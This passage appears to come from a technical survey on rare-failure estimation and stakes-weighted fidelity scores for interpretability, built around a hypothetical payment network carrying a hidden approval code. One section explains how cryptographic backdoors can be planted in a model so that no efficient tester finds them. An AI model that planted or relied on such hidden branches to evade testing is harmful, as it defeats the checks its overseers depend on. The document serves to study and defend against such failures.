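| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
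| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, but the version that treats positions separately got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The payment network's code is an extreme case, since its six digits affect the output only in combination.

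The ranking depends on how the score handles failed searches. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Fitting that curve required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu changed both the scoring and the estimator. Their estimator uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In the payment network, 46.9 percent of references match the code in at least one digit. Of those, 24.4 percent match in at least two, and the shares for the remaining steps are 13.9, 8.0, 4.3 and 1.8 percent. The product of the six shares is 1 in a million, but even the rarest step succeeds about once in 55 tries.

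Parulekar and Liu apply the idea to activations near the model's output:

1. Collect 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs. Score each by how close the target token comes to being the model's choice.
2. Keep the best 40 percent and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy in 900 small random steps. Reject any step that falls below the level reached so far. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the moves realistic.
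4. Repeat until the target token wins, and multiply the shares that survived each stage.

If 40 percent of the samples survive each stage, estimating the probability of a 1-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages. The method doesn't need an actual input that triggers the event, so it can give a nonzero estimate even when a search finds none. But the final activations may be ones that no text can produce.

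Splitting, like importance sampling, needs a gradual signal. Using m as the score gives six steps in the payment network, but under the approval score a reference with five correct digits ranks no higher than one with none. Fitting a distribution to activations after the detector doesn't help either, because the detector is 0 on every ordinary payment in the sample, so the fitted distribution contains no information about how often it is 1.

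Their scoring rule, the *shifted-power Bregman loss*, stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = r

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability p at every value between p and the estimate r, giving more weight to values near zero. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. When α is 2, underestimates get the larger penalty, and without ε the rule is the same as Wu and Hilton's. Multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

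| Method | α = 1.5 (1, 2, 4 layers) | α = 2 (1, 2, 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,550 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8; 2,020; 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000; 338,000; 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |

Importance sampling now comes last, probably mainly because its searches often found nothing and this rule counts the resulting zeros instead of adjusting them. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results. That method tends to overestimate, so it ranks first at α = 2. Someone deciding whether a network is safe to use may well prefer an estimator that errs high.

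None of the methods is precise. A loss of 17 at α = 1.5 corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110, though a few much larger errors may account for much of it. The true values are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion event occurred only about four times in the reference runs. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5. Splitting also took about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for quadratic logit decomposition.

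The estimates depend heavily on the choice of fitted distribution. In a check on twelve targets with hexadecimal inputs, eleven estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a Gaussian, compared with one using the heavier-tailed distribution from the main experiments. Researchers without true values to compare with would have trouble knowing which distribution to trust, and Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

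### Rare outputs for a fixed input

Yang and colleagues study a different source of rarity, the partly random way a language model chooses its words. They hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model will produce a certain kind of output, such as one in which a particular token appears somewhere in the next 50 tokens.

*Iterative unalignment* is a form of importance sampling in which the sampling distribution Q is itself a language model, a copy of the original with slightly altered parameters. Training makes the event more likely under the copy, but penalizes the copy for departing too far from the original, since large departures make the importance weights unstable.

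The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, in GPT-2 small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For ten single-token events in GPT-2 with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 percent of the time. With outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples on average, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute.

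Events that required three tokens were harder to estimate. The method reduced total computation by at most a factor of 35 when the tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and by at most a factor of 11 when they could appear in any order. For the most common of these events, training the copy took more computation than it saved.

Training needs a signal here too, but Yang and colleagues keep it separate from the definition of the event. The signal can be high on outputs where the event doesn't happen, which only wastes some samples. It must not be low for any important way the event can happen, because the copy may then rarely produce those outputs. The estimate can then be wrong, as it was with the second reference code, without any sign of the error in the samples.

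The payment network always gives the same answer to the same payment, so for a fixed payment there is nothing random to estimate. The method could instead be applied to the inputs, by training a generator of realistic payments to produce more of those that raise some signal. A match in the code's first digit would be enough to start with, because every payment with the code has it, but someone has to find that signal inside the network. In the single-token experiments, the signal was the model's own probability for the target token, which is almost the event itself. The large efficiency gains in those experiments are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for events without a known good signal.

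### Branches that no efficient tester can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can add a branch to a model so that no efficient tester who only runs the model has a realistic chance of finding an input on which it differs from the original. Whoever added the branch can use a secret key to produce such inputs at will.

This can happen in a version of the payment network that accepts any reference that is a valid *digital signature* for the payment, instead of one fixed code. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can feasibly produce. Every payment has its own valid references, and a nearly valid one looks no different from a random one, so importance sampling and splitting would have nothing to guide them toward a valid one. A high-level model that refuses all over-limit payments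 would pass every output test that the bank could practically run, yet a thief with the key could get any payment approved.

Estimating the probability would not help much either. A researcher who recognized the signature check could correctly conclude that a random reference almost never passes it. The probability under D would be practically zero, and the researcher could infer nothing from it about payments from the thief.

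A tester who can look inside the network is in a better position, because if a single neuron holds the result of the signature check, setting it to "valid" exposes the branch. An interchange intervention can do this only if the source payment has a valid signature, but random noise on unmapped neurons might also expose the branch. Inspection won't always work, though. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed changes that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights.

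Their theorem concerns deliberate changes to a network. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces branches of this kind, and there is no obvious reason why reducing average error would produce a signature check. The theorem also doesn't imply that simpler branches are hard to find, as the search through the detector's neuron shows. It matters most when a bank gets its network from a supplier it doesn't trust, because then no practical number of test payments can rule out a hidden exception.

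## Weighting inputs by their stakes

Even when tests find a rare exception, it barely changes a fidelity score. IIA counts a mistake of a few cents and a theft of ten million dollars as one disagreement each. A score could instead weight each disagreement by the harm it causes.

### The expected cost of disagreement

Give each input x a *stakes weight* w(x), a number for how much a disagreement on x counts. The *stakes-weighted disagreement* is the average of weight times disagreement under the evaluation distribution D:

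E_D[ w(x) × 1[ N(x) ≠ H(x) ] ]

For interchange interventions, x is a pair of base and source inputs. The formula gives the ordinary disagreement rate if every weight is 1, and the expected cost of disagreement per input if the weights are sums of money.

The idea is decades old in software testing. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, measured a program's unreliability by the expected cost of its failures in actual use, so that severe failures count more than mild ones. Weighting by stakes is not yet standard in interpretability. The evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues uses loss recovery, behavioural coverage and unexplained variance to measure how much behaviour an explanation accounts for, and none of these depends on consequences.

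Suppose that an error near the limit in the payment network costs the bank 1 dollar, mostly for handling the complaint, and that a wrongful approval costs 1,000,000 dollars.

| | Share of payments | Cost each | Expected cost per payment | Share of disagreements | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors near the limit | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 99.995% | 2% |
| Wrongful approvals | 0.00005% | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.005% | 98% |

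The total is 0.51 dollars per payment, and nearly all of it comes from one disagreement in 20,000. This result is not very sensitive to the assumed costs. The branch accounts for most of the total as long as a wrongful approval costs more than 20,000 times as much as an error near the limit.

Counting costs also changes which high-level model looks best. Suppose the researchers can extend theirs in one of two ways:

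| High-level model | Score | Expected cost of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every payment over the limit | 98.99995% | 0.51 |
| The same, but also reproduces the errors near the limit | 99.99995% | 0.50 |
| The same as the original, but also includes the code | 99% | 0.01 |

A researcher guided by IIA would make the wrong improvement. Reproducing the errors near the limit raises the score by a whole percentage point but removes only 2 percent of the cost, while adding the code barely changes the score and removes 98 percent.

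### Similarity function, distribution or statistic

Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* defines a graded score for which the researcher chooses the similarity function, the distribution and the statistic. The researcher can account for stakes in any of these choices, but each has different side effects.

The simplest way to weight inputs by their stakes is to replace the same-or-different comparison with a cost, and keep D and the mean. Geiger and colleagues give a small example of a similarity function that measures the size of the error. Their high-level model adds two whole numbers after dropping the last digit of each. It is off by 10 whenever the dropped digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45 percent of the time, so the average error is 4.5. In their definition, the similarity function takes only values of the high-level model's variables. A cost can therefore depend on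 the amount of a payment if the high-level model has a variable for it, but not on a reference code that the model leaves out. This restriction isn't a problem for the payment network, because the amount, the limit and the two outputs are enough to calculate the cost.

Researchers can also put the stakes into the distribution. They draw each input with a probability proportional to w(x) × D(x) and then count disagreements in the ordinary way. The two versions are related by

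stakes-weighted disagreement = average weight × disagreement rate under the new distribution

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proves a related result for training classifiers. Changing the proportions of the two classes in the training data can take the place of giving their errors different weights.

The resulting percentage can be badly misleading, though. Wrongly approving a payment well over the limit would cost a million dollars with or without the code, so all such payments get a weight of 1,000,000. They make up about half of all payments, so the average weight is about 500,000. The disagreement rate under the new distribution is then 0.51 / 500,000, or about 1 in a million, so weighting by stakes raises the score from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent. This happens because the new tests consist almost entirely of payments well over the limit, where the network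 nearly always does what the high-level model predicts. To get back to 0.51 dollars, the bank has to multiply the disagreement rate by the average weight.

One advantage of changing the distribution is that it can add inputs from outside the support of D. These inputs don't affect an average under D, whatever their weight.

The statistic uses the least information, because it is computed from a list of results without the inputs that produced them. It can therefore only give more weight to larger results, for example by averaging the worst 1 percent. Like the maximum, this is useful only if some failures count as larger than others.

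### Bounds for unknown weights

Often nobody can say which inputs have high stakes, but we can still ask how large the stakes-weighted disagreement could be, given the score. Suppose the weights are scaled to average 1 under D, and none exceeds W. Let p be the disagreement rate, and let d be 1 on inputs where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere.

- Since w is at most W, the average of w × d is at most W × p.
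- Since d is at most 1, the average of w × d is at most the average of w, which is 1.

The stakes-weighted disagreement is therefore at most the smaller of 1 and W × p. If W × p is below 1, it reaches this bound when every input in the disagreement set has weight W and the remaining weight is spread evenly over the other inputs. If W × p is 1 or more, it reaches the bound when every input in the disagreement set has weight 1/p and the other inputs have weight 0.

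| Score | W = 1 | W = 10 | W = 20 | W = 100 | W = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |

A score of 99 percent guarantees nothing once W reaches 100, and a score of 95 percent guarantees nothing once W reaches 20. Weights this large can easily occur. If the average payment is 100 dollars and stakes are proportional to the amount, a payment of 10,000 dollars has a weight of 100.

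The bound is pessimistic once the observed failures have been examined. In the payment network, weights of 100 reach it only if all the stakes are on errors of a few cents, which the bank knows do little harm. The remaining risk is a kind of failure that hasn't appeared in testing. After 10,000 tests, its rate could still be up to 3 in 10,000, so the tests guarantee nothing about it once W is above about 3,300. Guarantees up to that limit are much better than the score alone gives, but they don't cover the case where all the weight is on the wrongful approvals, which takes a W of 2 million.

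### Conditional value at risk

This bound is a special case of a measure that is common in finance. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of cases. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, also give it in an equivalent form. If the worst share is 1/W, then

CVaR = the largest possible average of w × loss

over all weights w that average 1 and lie between 0 and W. To make the weighted average as large as possible, one gives the highest permitted weight to the largest losses until the weight runs out, which happens after a share 1/W of the cases.

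With a score of 99 percent and a W of 50, for example, the worst 2 percent of tests contain all the failures and an equal number of passes, so their average loss is 0.5, which is W × p. Because many tests have the same loss, the cut-off can fall among tests with equal results. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for discrete losses like these. CVaR is the ordinary average at W = 1 and approaches the maximum as W grows.

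CVaR is more informative when the losses are costs. In the payment network, the 99th percentile of the cost is 1 dollar, because almost all of the worst 1 percent are errors near the limit. The average cost over that 1 percent is 51 dollars, and over the worst one in a million it is about 500,000 dollars. Chow and colleagues recommend CVaR for such rare and possibly disastrous events, which a percentile doesn't account for. These are the true values, but a sample of 10,000 payments will probably contain no wrongful approval, and then its worst 1 percent will also average about 1 dollar.

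The weights can also represent how much more common an input might be than assumed. Chow and colleagues study decisions made in a series of steps, and prove that CVaR equals the expected loss under the worst possible error in the probabilities, given a limit on how many times more likely a whole sequence can become. Doubling the probability of each of ten steps in a row makes the sequence 1,024 times more likely, and the limit must allow for that. For the bank, a W of 1,000 covers a thief who makes payments with the code 1,000 times as common. The branch's share of wrong approvals then rises from 5 in 10 million to 5 in 10,000.

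With a same-or-different comparison, the worst-case weighting never reverses IIA's ranking of high-level models, because the smaller of 1 and W × p never falls as p rises. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for classifiers under a wide family of limits on the weights. The classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 100 percent. They attribute this to both the same-or-different comparison and how freely the weights can vary, and they respond by adding assumptions about how the distribution can change. The bank could assume, for instance, that stakes depend only on the amount of a payment. Then no weighting could put all the stakes on the individual payments that happened to fail.

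### Testing important inputs more often

Counting important inputs more is different from testing them more often, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that 1 percent of payments are large. The network and the high-level model disagree on 10 percent of the large payments and 1 percent of the others. Each disagreement costs 100 dollars on a large payment and 1 dollar on any other. The researchers choose large payments for half of their tests.

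| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that fail | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% | 5.5% |
| Disagreement rate among real payments | 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% | 1.09% |
| Expected cost per payment | 0.01 × 10% × 100 + 0.99 × 1% × 1 | 0.11 dollars |

To estimate the disagreement rate, the researchers must undo the oversampling by weighting each large payment by 0.02 (0.01/0.5) and each of the others by 1.98 (0.99/0.5). To estimate the expected cost, they must also multiply each failure by its cost. Testing large payments more often doesn't change the expected value of either estimate, but it makes the cost estimate more precise. With 10,000 tests, its standard error is about 0.005 dollars, compared with 0.032 dollars if the researchers sample payments at their natural frequency.

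### Certified Interventional Fidelity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this kind of correction to fidelity scores. It treats IIA and similar scores as averages of a number between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and puts a confidence interval around the estimate.

Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. A *confidence sequence* solves this with one interval after every test, constructed so that all of them together contain the true average with, say, 95 percent probability. The simple version divides the permitted error δ among the tests:

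δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

interval after n tests = estimate ± √( ln(2/δ_n) / 2n )

The shares δ_n add up to δ. After 5,000 tests, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 4.6 percentage points, compared with plus or minus 1.9 for an interval that allows only one look.

A tighter version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the average, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on the test results at odds that would be fair if that value were right. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method drops a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars. The remaining values form the interval, which is much narrower when the results vary little.

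Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten MNIST digits with smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. In each test, every kept neuron's activation had a fixed probability of being swapped.

| How the 256 neurons were chosen or built | Score, swap probability 50% | Score, swap probability 10% | Tests to certify 90%, simple | Tests to certify 90%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
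| Neurons whose activations vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging neurons by learned linear maps | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| At random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The last two columns are for a swap probability of 10 percent. At 50 percent, none of the smaller networks came near 90 percent. The choice of interventions thus matters far more than the statistical error. Asiaee recommends reporting scores for several choices.

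On the name task in GPT-2 small, the tests restored the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads after a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the network's preference for the right name came back. The estimates were between 95.9 and 97.2 percent. With 2,000 tests, the simple intervals extended about 7 percentage points on each side of the estimate, and the betting intervals about half a point. For the largest circuit, 357 tests were enough to certify 95 percent recovery.

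These test counts are small because they certify only modest levels of agreement. Even a copy that keeps all 512 neurons, and so agrees on every test, needs 64 tests to certify 90 percent agreement and 125 to certify 95 percent. At that rate, certifying that a copy disagrees with the original on fewer than 1 in a million inputs would take more than 6 million tests.

### Why the correction does not count stakes

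*Certified Interventional Fidelity* also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that they expect to fail or that have a high impact. If Π is the stated distribution of interventions and S is one that favours the suspicious ones, the tests come from a mixture:

q = (1 − α) × Π + α × S

As in importance sampling, the method multiplies each result by Π/q. Since q is at least (1 − α) × Π, this ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 for the α of 0.3 used in the main experiments. The cap keeps a single odd result from dominating the estimate.

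These weights have nothing to do with stakes. In the corrected average, q cancels:

sum of q × (Π/q) × result = sum of Π × result

The right-hand side is the original score under Π. The correction works in the opposite direction from stakes weighting, because it gives a test less weight the more often the mixture picks it. If S picks an intervention 100 times as often as Π does, the mixture picks it 30.7 times as often, and each failure on it counts about a thirtieth as much. Asiaee intends this, with good reason, so that a reported score doesn't depend on where the researchers looked for failures. But a bank that used the method on the payment network would still get a score of 99 percent.

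The mixture also applies only to interventions, and base inputs still come from their ordinary distribution. In the payment network, the base payment has to carry the code, so the mixture would not make the branch occur more often. It could in the variant where the code suppresses the over-limit signal, because the source payment is part of the intervention.

There is little evidence that such sampling finds failures faster. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests over five runs to show that one of the smaller networks scored below 70 percent, compared with 88 for plain random sampling, though the learning sampler was faster in three of the five runs. That network failed on about 45 percent of tests, so failures were easy to find with either method. The same sampler needed 3,800 tests to show that a better network scored at least 90 percent, while random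 sampling needed 1,217. Neither comparison involved rare failures, which are where a good sampler would help most.

A researcher can use the same method for costs by dividing each cost by the largest possible one, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and then multiplying the interval by the largest cost. This makes the interval very wide. After 10,000 tests of the payment network, the simple version gives an expected cost of about 0.01 dollars, plus or minus 34,000. Counting wrongful approvals directly gives a tighter bound. If none has occurred in 10,000 tests, their rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so their expected cost is probably below 300 dollars per payment. Lowering that bound to 1 dollar would take 3 million tests without a wrongful approval, and this network would have a 78 percent chance of making at least one in that many tests.

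Cutting off extreme values, as Asiaee does for GPT-2, would make the intervals narrower. Asiaee scores an intervention as 0 if it has no effect, and also if it makes the network's preference far worse than the corrupted prompt did. Asiaee justifies the cutoff by arguing that extreme values often come from unnatural internal states. But in a score meant to reflect stakes, the extreme values are the most important ones to keep.

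### Where the weights come from

The bank could assign weights by *kind of input*, for example by payment amount or account type. It can do this before running any tests and use the weights to decide what to test. But the weight is then the same whichever way the network errs, so refusing to pay a company's salaries might count the same as paying a thief an equal sum.

Weighting by the *action taken* distinguishes these two errors. Approvals move money and are hard to reverse, so the bank might count every wrong approval as 1,000,000 dollars and every wrong refusal as 1 dollar. However, about half of the errors near the limit are also approvals, and these would now cost an average of 5,000 dollars per payment. The branch, still at 0.50 dollars, would again contribute very little, only 0.01 percent of the total.

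Comparing the cost of the network's output with the cost of the high-level model's output on the same input works better. If the network approves a payment that the high-level model refuses, the cost is the amount over the limit. If it refuses one that the high-level model approves, the cost is that of handling a complaint. A disagreement over a few cents then counts for much less than a theft. Elkan studies similar cost tables, which give a penalty for each kind of error, and warns that people can easily write down one that is economically incoherent.

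Sometimes the network does better than the high-level model. Suppose that once in 2 million payments the network also refuses a stolen-card payment that the high-level model approves, saving the bank 1,000,000 dollars. If the score subtracts savings from losses, these refusals exactly offset the wrongful approvals, and the expected cost falls to 0.01 dollars. The same cancellation affects causal scrubbing, and adding up losses and savings separately prevents it.

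Assigning costs to interchange interventions is harder, because nobody swaps activations in a working payment system. In half of the swaps that expose the branch, the base payment is under the limit, so approving it in practice would be correct. A cost based on the base payment would then be zero, even though the swap is as good evidence of the branch as any other. It therefore seems best to apply costs only to ordinary runs and to investigate every failed swap.

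For many networks, there is no obvious way to weight inputs by their stakes. A payment can be weighted by its amount, but a language model's bad medical advice has no such figure, and two reasonable people could give it weights that differ by a factor of a thousand. Researchers can at least report the expected loss under several sets of weights and see whether the choice of high-level model changes.

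### The circularity objection

A more basic objection is that stakes weighting is circular. How much a disagreement matters depends on what the network does on that input. A bank that already knew the network approves payments with the code would not need a score to find this out, and on inputs that nobody has tried, the bank knows neither the network's output nor how much a disagreement would matter.

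The definition isn't circular, because a rule for calculating costs is different from a list of costs. The bank's rule takes a payment and the two outputs and returns an amount of money. The bank can write down the rule before running any tests and without knowing about the code. When someone later runs an over-limit payment that carries the code, the rule returns the right cost without any change.

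The estimate still depends on that payment appearing in the sample. Without it, the estimated cost is around 0.01 dollars, a fiftieth of the true value, and weighting does not make such a payment appear more often. The cost rule helps somewhat with the search, because we can use it to define the event to look for as "a disagreement that costs more than 100,000 dollars", without referring to the code.

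The objection is stronger when researchers need to know the stakes in advance to decide which inputs to test. For the payment network, they can use the largest loss that any output could cause, which is easy to work out for each payment because there are only two outputs. A language model could in principle give a harmful answer to almost any prompt, so the greatest possible harm is about the same across prompts and does not help researchers choose between them. Any weights that differ between prompts have to be based on a guess about what the model will do.

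Systems that act in several steps have a related problem. Suppose a network opens a new account for a customer and, three steps later, transfers money to it. Opening the account loses no money by itself, so a rule that weights each step separately would give a disagreement there a weight of zero. Researchers would have to run the network to the end and base the weight on the outcome of the whole sequence.

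The bank can also strengthen the guarantee by reducing the largest possible cost. Suppose it requires a person to approve any payment that exceeds the limit by more than 100,000 dollars. After 10,000 tests without a wrongful approval, the ceiling on the expected cost of wrongful approvals falls from 300 dollars per payment to 30, as long as the person doesn't approve whatever the network approves. Getting the same improvement from testing alone would take 100,000 tests without a wrongful approval.
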